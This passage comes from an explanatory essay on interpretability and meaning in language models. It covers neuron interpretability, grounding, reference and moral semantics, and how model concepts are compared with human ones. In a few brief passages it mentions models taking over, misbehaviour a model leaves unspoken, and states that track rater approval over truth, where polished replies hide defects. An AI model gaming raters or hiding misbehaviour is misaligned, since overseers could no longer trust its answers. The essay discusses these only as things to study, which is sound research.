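In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role a vector too, multiplying each word by its role and adding the products. Let "guard" be (1, 2) and "prisoner" (3, 1), and let (1, 0) stand for the one who harms and (0, 1) for the one who suffers the harm. The two sentences become

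$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain sum would be (4, 3) in both cases, but in the tables the left column always holds whoever did the harm. The drawback is that the tables get large. With 300 numbers per word and 10 roles, a sentence takes 3,000 numbers, and putting one sentence inside another ("the warden denied that the guard harmed the prisoner") multiplies the count again.

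Nobody builds role vectors into a language model, but training seems to produce something that serves part of their purpose. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying that two people lived in different countries. They found that a model marks each person and that person's country with related vectors. When they swapped the two people's vectors inside the activations, the model swapped its answers about who lived where. The experiment used simple pairings in short texts, so it doesn't show that models can keep track of roles in a long story where several characters lie.

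Swapping the roles in a sentence is a simple way to test a moral direction in embedding space. If "the bystander stopped the attacker" and "the attacker stopped the bystander" have the same projection onto the direction, it captures which words appear but not who did what to whom.

### More concepts than dimensions

Llama 3's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and people have far more than 4,096 concepts. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the model could represent at most 4,096 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models use more directions than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap somewhat.

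Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that together represent five concepts. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 represent "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 represent "apple". But if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the model might treat the combination as "apple".

The overlap between directions shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at full strength also gives a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 on each neighbouring direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The overlaps from a hundred other concepts at full strength would typically add up to only about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. A model can therefore hold a great many directions if only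 a few are in use at once, but a sentence's projection on a moral direction will always include small contributions from the other concepts in the sentence.

### Do single neurons have meanings?

Researchers choose directions, whereas neurons are parts of the model itself. A neuron in an MLP reads the residual stream $x$, computes how strongly to fire, $a_i$, and adds that amount of a fixed vector $w_i$ back to the stream:

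$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

So each neuron has its own direction. If these directions corresponded to concepts, researchers could tell which concepts a model was using by listing the neurons that fire. For years most researchers thought this was hopeless. Their best-known counterexample was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from Google, that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was proposed as an explanation, in which a model with too few neurons represents several unrelated concepts with each one. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional models that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list.

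In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make this case, withdrew it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the early examples. He blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on design faults and weak tools. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser concepts rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had neurons for particular kinds.

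Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. A common thread is easy to find after the fact, so cases where the explanation could have failed are better evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

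Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's firing) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures aren't comparable. The older one comes from GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard or both.

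Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak firings. His "Titanic" neuron, for instance, also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

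Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire then ran tests that rely less on anyone's sense of what belongs together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron firings on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because even an overly broad description such as "American states" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong firings with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have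 several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They read the neurons' outputs with a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This test could miss a neuron that adds one concept in one text and a different concept in another. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented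 something related to the fact.

A neuron can be clean without representing a concept. A neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its single function concerns a name, not a person. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for "Colorado" that occasionally responds to "tornado", a word with a similar ending but hardly any connection in meaning. A neuron that added "fair" for fair trials, fair weather and funfairs might also count as clean, but it would be a poor guide to whether a model is representing the concept of justice.

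Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, that also wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the rest have to overlap. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether concepts are already separate in the neurons, before the model adds the neurons' outputs together.

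A moral direction could draw on many neurons at once. Its projection is a sum of contributions from whatever has written to the stream, and neuron $i$ contributes

$$\frac{a_i\,(w_i\cdot d)}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

If a rescue story has a projection of 0.8, researchers could check whether 0.7 of it comes from neurons that respond to helping and 0.1 from neurons that respond to cheerful wording, or the other way round. This check is only as reliable as the descriptions of the neurons, and Nanda doubts that such descriptions can ever guarantee a complete picture. He imagines the neuron for pointed objects contributing to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Anthropic's interpretability team has also become less focused on completeness, shifting from decomposing whole models towards nearer-term safety work, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put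 into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

The choice of texts is another weak point in Goodfire's results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results depend on, and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to an assistant) and prompts designed to break a model's rules. Prompts of the last kind test a model's values most, and a neuron that behaves predictably on encyclopedia articles might not do so on them.

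*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text without any further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did. A direction fitted to sentences that people have already sorted still seems better for telling good from bad, but the neurons may be more useful for finding out what that direction has picked up.

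## Do a language model's words mean or refer to anything?

An embedding direction from bad to good summarises how people use many words. People who agree on all the measurements still disagree about whether the direction is also about goodness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2022 survey found that researchers in natural language processing were about evenly split on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

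Some of the disagreement comes from people having different words in mind. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking students what "red" means. They mention colours, wavelengths or cells in the eye, but children learn the word from red things without knowing any of this. Nobody can teach a child the word "justice" by pointing to it. A model trained only on text seems to lack something essential if "red" is the typical word, but may lack rather little if "justice" is.

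### The octopus on the cable

The best-known case against meaning in language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, which is the marks, sounds or gestures of a language, from communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey or get done. Meaning is a relation between the two:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intents, and $M$ pairs each expression with the intents that people can use it for. For example, it pairs "Open the window!" with the intent to have the window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A model that learns only to predict text is trained on members of $E$ but not of $I$. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the pairs, however much text it is trained on.

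Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" or "rope" with real objects, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send, and A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what to tell her. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

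Later models do much better. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that these models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and so retells the story with an octopus that A may never detect. This version relies on the intuition that even perfect replies would mean nothing in themselves, and it no longer predicts any failure. Bender and Koller had already taken a similar position on translation. If programs that had only seen separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as programs trained on paired translations, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is consistent, but it means success at translation couldn't count against their view.

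They also argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. This is less convincing. A pocket calculator answers more addition problems than anyone could list, because it applies a rule instead of looking up the answers.

Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it applies to systems that learn only from predicting strings. They accept that pictures, reading-comprehension exercises or unit tests (short checks in which programmers specify what a program should return) could teach some meaning. People's ratings of a model's answers also contain some information about what those people wanted. The argument therefore applies to base models, but how much it applies to an assistant after post-training depends on how much of people's intent the ratings convey.

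### How much can text reveal?

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith, 2021) formalizes the point about unit tests. Its learner is never shown what an expression stands for. It can only check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information a line of code asserting "2 + 2 equals 4" provides. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression so that the representations show exactly which expressions are equivalent.

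This is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner puts all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression in the list that has the same value. For "3 + 1", it queries whether the value matches that of "0", "1", "2", "3" and "4" in turn, and gets its first yes at "4". It also arrives at "4" for "2 + 2", so it can identify the two sums as equivalent without any concept of number.

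Without that assumption, the method fails. "x + 1" equals "2" only when x is 1, so a match in one context doesn't show that two expressions are equivalent. They must match in every context, and there may be infinitely many. After a million matches, a learner still can't rule out that the expressions differ in the next context. Merrill and colleagues prove that no program can succeed for some families of languages whose expressions depend on context in this way. English has many expressions that depend on context, such as "I", "here" and "she deserved it".

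The negative result sets a high standard, since it requires exact knowledge of which expressions are equivalent. Children also hear a finite number of sentences, and adults still argue about whether "murder" and "wrongful killing" are equivalent. The positive result is limited too. A learner who is told which acts have the same value can sort acts into two groups, but can't tell which group is the good one. If every kind act had the value "bad" and every cruel act the value "good", the learner would be told exactly the same things.

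But ordinary text contains other clues. People recommend what they call good, thank others for it and try to get more of it, and they don't do these things with what they call bad. Whether such clues could amount to meaning depends on what meaning is.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. For example, people understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine can exist, and they can work out which part of the city the "king of San Francisco" would live in even though there is no such king.

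Even for "postage stamp", it is hard to specify everything the term could refer to. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or, among intelligent ants, be a scent instead of a piece of paper. People can see that each of these would be a stamp without having considered them in advance. They all play the same role, in that someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, the concept of a stamp changed slightly too. Piantadosi and Hill therefore defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning consists largely in its relations to other concepts. In physics, for example, most people who use $F=ma$ to relate force, mass and acceleration could say very little about what any of the three ultimately is.

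If this is right, finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, not just its training data or objective. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts. Similarly, people meant something by the word "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach these roles because people's concepts shaped the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colours, which suggests that even "red" has a role that writing partly preserves. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that mountains and trails occur together in people's experience, so the words occur together in what people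 write. They suggest that this causal chain might be all the grounding that a model's words need. But they note that "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings, and that the Portuguese equivalents are also close together, though there are no dragons to cause the pattern. A well-defined position in an embedding space is therefore no evidence that a word refers to something real.

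One objection is that roles alone can't account for meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inferences has to connect words with the world somewhere, as when someone points and says, "This is a cat." Piantadosi and Hill accept much of this. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others, and they expect models to get closer to human meanings with richer experience.

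Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's *Holism* (1992) raised a different problem for the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. If all of a concept's relations belong to its meaning, two people who disagree about anything related to stamps mean different things by "stamp". If only some relations count, the theory has to specify which ones. A natural reply is that these relations can be more or less alike, and that people need only similar meanings, not identical ones. This suits researchers who already measure similarity, but it doesn't settle whether two people with different views about fairness disagree about the same thing or are talking about different things.

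### Does a model contain a dictionary?

Even if meaning is a matter of roles, a model might not store the roles of individual words anywhere. Some philosophers and psychologists have suggested that people understand whole utterances without keeping a fixed meaning for each word, a view François Recanati called meaning eliminativism. A transformer could work the same way. Its initial embeddings, which are the same in every context, might be placeholders or contain only information about grammar and spelling, with attention adding everything else.

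Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an open model from 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding. They used k-means clustering to sort the initial embeddings into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. Many clusters contained only symbols or fragments of words, and they set 74 aside as uninteresting. They list 67 others as clear examples of grouping by meaning, including clusters for body parts, sports and smells. "Horrible" and "terrible" are in one cluster, and "fantastic" and "amazing" are in another. But "sadness", "anxiety" and "excitement" share a cluster, as one would expect if closeness reflects which words can replace each other.

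Since almost any group of words can seem to have a theme, Grindrod and Grindrod also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words on five measures:

| Measure | What people rated or reported | Clusters with an unusual mix |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | whether the word stands for something one can perceive | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | how old people are when they learn it | 36 |
| Valence | how pleasant it is | 27 |
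| Iconicity | how far its form resembles its meaning, as with "boom" | 9 |
| Taboo | how close it is to a swear word | 6 |

For each cluster, they calculated how likely its mix of ratings would be if its words were drawn at random. The cluster with "horrible" has 340 words with valence ratings, and 79% of them (270) are in the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% in the vocabulary as a whole. The cut-off was a probability of 1 in 20,000, so 1,000 comparisons should produce only 0.05 false positives. In total, 73 clusters met the cut-off on at least one measure.

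Luck is therefore less of a concern than the possibility that a cluster tracks something that merely accompanies the measure. For example, the cluster of medical terms counts as sensitive to taboo, probably because it includes words like "cancer", but it is about medicine. Grindrod and Grindrod also suspect that iconicity may really reflect how short the words are. Luck remains a concern for two of the taboo clusters, which the researchers discount because each had only one rated word.

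These findings rule out two eliminativist accounts of this model: that its initial embeddings are empty placeholders, and that they contain only information about grammar and spelling. They don't settle whether people have fixed word meanings. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that models need a store of word meanings to process text, but the embeddings could contain information about meaning that the model doesn't need. Testing this would require erasing that information and checking whether the later layers could compensate.

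The clusters also don't show that the words refer to anything. RoBERTa has a cluster for "God", "Jesus" and "deity", and would presumably have it whether or not any god existed. The valence result does show that some information about pleasantness is present before the model takes any context into account. So if a moral direction sorts sentences correctly, researchers should check how well they could sort the same sentences just by adding up the pleasantness of the separate words.

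### Borrowed reference

If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they haven't said anything. But if Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend, he has said something false, because it was Gödel who proved this. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a model's sentences are more like the ants' pattern or Luke's message.

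Suppose that Luke's only source on Peano was a single sentence containing this mistake, so that the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. His message is still a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, so his beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's history makes the connection. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This view is called externalism because what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

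Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet identical to Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But Earth's word referred to H₂O and Twin Earth's to XYZ, because each community had used the word for what was in its own rivers. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts who can tell the difference.

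If this is right, a model's words could refer even though form doesn't determine reference, since Luke's words refer and form doesn't determine their reference either. The people who wrote the sentences in a model's training data were referring to things, so those sentences are more than bare strings. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words could inherit that reference, provided the model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense.

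*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use the word as others do, a condition that comes from Kripke himself. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated, because young children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. An implicit aim of conforming to other people's usage might be enough, and they leave open whether models have one. Next-word training does make a model conform to that usage, but a thing can conform without aiming to, as a river conforms to its bed. Anyone who requires an aim therefore needs more evidence than the conformity itself.

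Under externalism, it is easy to refer to something, so reference shows very little about competence. Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him. Similarly, a model's word "justice" could refer to justice even if the model misjudged every case. Establishing that the word refers is still useful, because the misjudgements would then be errors about justice rather than correct statements about some other concept.

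### What did training select for?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knows no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Programs that manipulate symbols by rules seem to be in the same position, and Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem remains when vectors replace the symbols, because a model then relates lists of numbers only to other lists of numbers. They call this the vector grounding problem.

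Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. The word "dog" might be connected with actual dogs (referential grounding), with stored sights and sounds (sensorimotor), with other words such as "pet" (relational), with what a conversation partner means by it (communicative), or with entries in a database (epistemic). Only the connection with actual dogs solves the problem. Processing images as well as text doesn't solve it by itself, because a stored picture of a dog is another representation, and something still has to make it represent dogs. They conclude that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to refer.

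Some researchers look for the missing connection between a language model's words and the world in the model's causal history. One family of philosophical theories explains what a state is about by its function. A heart pumps and also thumps, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, a state in a frog's brain is about flies if frogs have it because it tracks flies. This allows the state to be mistaken, as when the frog snaps at a pellet. On such a theory, what a model's states are about depends on what training rewarded them for tracking.

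Training on next-word prediction favours internal states that help predict text. These states usually track the world too, because most people write true things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But when many people write something false, such as that humans use only a tenth of their brains, a state that training kept only because it predicts text should follow the popular mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière are most optimistic about models that developers have adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters can compare an answer with the facts, so their feedback can favour states that track something beyond the text.

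But raters reward what they believe or like. If they can't check an answer, a state that tracks their approval gets the same reward as one that tracks the truth. Philosophers discuss the same problem with frogs. A frog's brain state may have the function of tracking flies or only small dark moving things, since in a pond they're nearly always the same. A defender can reply that training histories contain more detail than ponds do, and that some of the rewarded cases will distinguish tracking the truth from tracking approval. Developers could also add such cases on purpose.

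### "Good" on Moral Twin Earth

Moral words may work differently from words like "coconut", "water" and "dog". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that they do in several papers, including *Troubles on Moral Twin Earth* (1992). They were arguing against philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who treated "good" much as Putnam treated "water". On Boyd's view, "good" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word.

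Horgan and Timmons imagine another twin planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants also use "good" and "right" to assess people and actions, and take these judgements seriously when deciding what to do. Suppose that a property related to good consequences regulates the use of these words on Earth, while a property related to duties regulates it on Moral Twin Earth, perhaps because the inhabitants there are somewhat more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise to one person to spare two others the same harm, and her twin says it is not.

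If "right" worked like "water", the Earthling and her twin would be talking about different properties, and both could be correct. Two chemists in the original story could settle their apparent dispute by agreeing to say "H₂O" and "XYZ". Treating the moral dispute the same way seems wrong to most people. The Earthling and her twin appear to disagree about what to do, and learning the causal history of their words wouldn't end the argument. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the property that regulates a moral word's use doesn't determine its meaning.

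Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that the example is weak evidence, because people's sense of how to translate a language that nobody speaks shows little about moral words. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree even if they mean different things by a word, for instance about which of two concepts of "right" should guide their decisions. If so, the Earthling and her twin could have a real dispute even if Boyd was correct about reference.

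Now suppose that a developer trains a model on the libraries of both planets and asks it what is right. On Bender and Koller's view, a base model's "right" would mean nothing, and readers on each planet would supply their own sense. Externalists would trace the word back to both communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate, as they think it is to a lesser degree for people. (How far real human cultures differ in this way is an empirical matter.)

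Under conceptual role theory, the answer depends on which relations count as part of a word's role. If the role of "right" is to recommend, praise and settle what to do, both planets have the same concept and the model has learned their disagreement about what is right. If the role includes every judgement about promises and harm, the model has learned two concepts with one name. Part of the word's role may also be hard to learn from text. Someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong usually feels some reluctance to do it. A model can represent the fact that people avoid what they call wrong without having any such tendency itself, and it would then lack the part of the role that matters most for alignment.

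On a functional theory, the answer depends on who rates the model's outputs. If the raters are from Earth, the model's state for "right" would come to track what they reward. If they reward flattery and a confident tone as well as what is right, the state might track a mixture of all three.

The word "good" may also not refer to anything, even when people use it. Ramidi and Scharp point out that many theorists think moral terms such as "good" and "ought" aren't about the world at all. On some of these views, to call an act good is to express support for it. A model's use of "good" then wouldn't be defective for lacking a referent, but it would matter a great deal whether the model had anything like support to express.

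### Do models grasp morality "in concept"?

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues that base models already have what they need. In its theory, an experience becomes a sign when it picks out another experience, and the concept of something consists of everything it signifies and everything that signifies it. The concept of fairness therefore includes impartiality, deserving a reward for effort, and all the other connections a child learns to make with the word.

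Pock and colleagues then treat a whole society as if it had concepts of this sort, which they call the social totality. It is full of contradictions, because people have fought over fairness for centuries. They regard the sum of all text as a very good model of the social totality, and a language model as an approximation of that text. A base model would therefore contain society's concept of morality along with its conflicts, and post-training would narrow this to the values of whoever does the training. They accept that some alignment is necessary in practice, but prefer methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles, because the model would already have the concepts used in any principles one might write.

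This is close to a conceptual role theory for societies, and it shares that theory's strengths. Writing does preserve a great many connections between fairness and other things. But as its proponents say, the claim depends on the model representing the social totality faithfully. They grant that training data may be unrepresentative and that cultures with mainly oral traditions are largely missing from it. The data probably has a subtler bias too, since people write more about broken promises than about the many that people keep.

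The theory has more difficulty with mistakes. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that finds nothing wrong with "helping a friend spread fake news". They suggest that one might treat this answer as evidence of a moral system that exists in society, perhaps one that puts loyalty first, instead of correcting it at once. They may be right, but the model may also have reacted to the pleasant words "helping a friend". To test this, one could describe the same act as passing on, at a friend's request, a story that one knows to be false. If the model now objects, its first answer reflected the wording and not a tradition of loyalty. The theory alone can't settle which explanation is correct, because it defines a concept as the sum of its connections and, by design, leaves out any real referent that the model could be wrong about.

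Even if the claim is true, "in concept" covers very little of what developers want. A base model could use the concept of cruelty to prevent suffering or to plan it. Pock and colleagues themselves observe that models fail to settle on one context as people do. A model that has the concept of a value may also fail to recognise it in a particular situation or to act on it. If the claim holds, it suggests that developers don't have to teach a model what fairness is, but still have to decide which conception of fairness the model should follow and make the model follow it.

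### Which of these disputes matter for alignment?

Some disputes about whether a model's words mean or refer to anything make no difference to what the model will do. Two researchers can disagree about whether a model has the intention it would need to borrow the name "Peano" and still expect exactly the same output from it. Their dispute might affect whether one can say that an assistant lied, and so who is responsible, but not whether steering makes the assistant more honest.

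The functional theory leads to predictions about whether a state tracks the quality of an answer or the raters' approval. The two should differ when a reply fools the raters, such as a polite, well-written reply that hides a defect. Researchers could project the model's activations for such replies onto a direction for good answers and see whether the projections follow quality or approval. They could also train copies of the model with different raters and check whether the direction changes. Conceptual role theory suggests looking for errors on subjects people write little about, either because they are too obvious to mention or because the people concerned don't write. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Ellie Pavlick's proposal to treat grounding as an empirical question, by checking whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

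Moral Twin Earth affects what counts as success, because researchers usually test a moral direction against people's ratings. A model that disagrees with the raters is wrong if "good" means whatever their community uses it for, but it might be right if "good" refers to something a whole community can be mistaken about. Its score would be low in either case. A model that agreed perfectly with raters from a slaveholding society would pass the same test.

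## How closely do a model's concepts match human ones?

People who disagree about whether a model's words refer to anything can still measure whether the model arranges its concepts as people do. Such measurements can support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that information can be decoded from the model's vectors, meaning that some calculation on them recovers, for example, which animals are dangerous. The second is that the vectors are organised as people's concepts are, with alligators about as close to tigers, and as far from dolphins, as people judge them to be. The third is that the model uses the information, for instance when someone asks where it is safe to swim. Information can be decodable even if the vectors aren't organised by it and the model doesn't use it.

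### Comparing two tables

The usual measure of organisation is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which quantifies representational alignment by comparing two systems' tables of distances. For example, people could rate how different each pair of pasta, noodles and roses is on a scale from 0 to 10, which gives one table. If a model represents pasta as (1, 0), noodles as (0.8, 0.6) and roses as (0, 1), subtracting each pair's cosine similarity from 1 gives the other table.

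| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Model's difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta and noodles | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| pasta and roses | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| noodles and roses | 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |

The last step is to correlate the two tables, usually by rank, because the units differ. With $n$ pairs and a difference in rank of $d_i$ for each pair, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6(0+1+1)}{3\times 8}=0.5$$

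Three pairs can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated systems would match perfectly one time in six. Real studies use many more items, such as 1,854 objects, which make about 1.7 million pairs.

RSA misses any difference that leaves the distances unchanged. For example, changing the sign of the first number in every vector leaves the model's table of distances the same. If that number ran from bad to good, a model with good and bad swapped would match people as well as one that had them right. RSA can also miss small differences that matter a great deal. If a model swapped an edible mushroom with its deadly lookalike, their distances from everything else would hardly change, and neither would the correlation. The result also depends on the choice of items, since a test with ten animals and ten tools mostly checks whether the model separates animals from tools.

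### Projecting words onto a scale

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are, and a single distance between their vectors can't express both facts. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) therefore compared embeddings with human judgments one feature at a time. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", averaged the nine differences, and projected the vectors for animal names onto the result.

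The idea of placing words between two opposites is older than embeddings. As Plisiecki recounts in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales such as cold to warm, and in 1957 they reported three main components of meaning. One was evaluation, roughly how good or bad a thing is.

Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger, sports by speed or cities by cost, drawn from nine categories and 17 features. Twenty-five people rated each combination. The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47. For two items picked at random, the projections gave the same order as people 65% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and one half of the raters agreed with the other half 88% of the time.

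The results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors. People agreed with one another about many of the features that the projections got wrong, so noisy ratings don't explain those failures. Grand and colleagues suggest that some features may be harder to learn because people describe them in inconsistent words or seldom write about them.

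Both ends of the scale were necessary. When the researchers projected onto only one end of each scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. This is to be expected, because opposites like "good" and "bad" are close together in embedding space.

These results are dated. According to the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey*, the team began the analysis in 2015, and its main embeddings came from GloVe, which gives each word a single vector of 300 numbers based on which words occur together. The results are still a useful baseline because they show how much information one can decode from co-occurrence alone. They can't show that a system uses that information, since GloVe is only a table of vectors and doesn't do anything with its scale of danger.

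### Which is the odd one out?

When people rate differences from 0 to 10, the results partly depend on how each person uses the numbers. The odd-one-out task avoids this by having people choose which of three objects is least like the other two. The third object also provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine.

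To turn such choices into vectors, researchers give each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative, and model the chance that someone pairs objects $i$ and $j$ and leaves out $k$:

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

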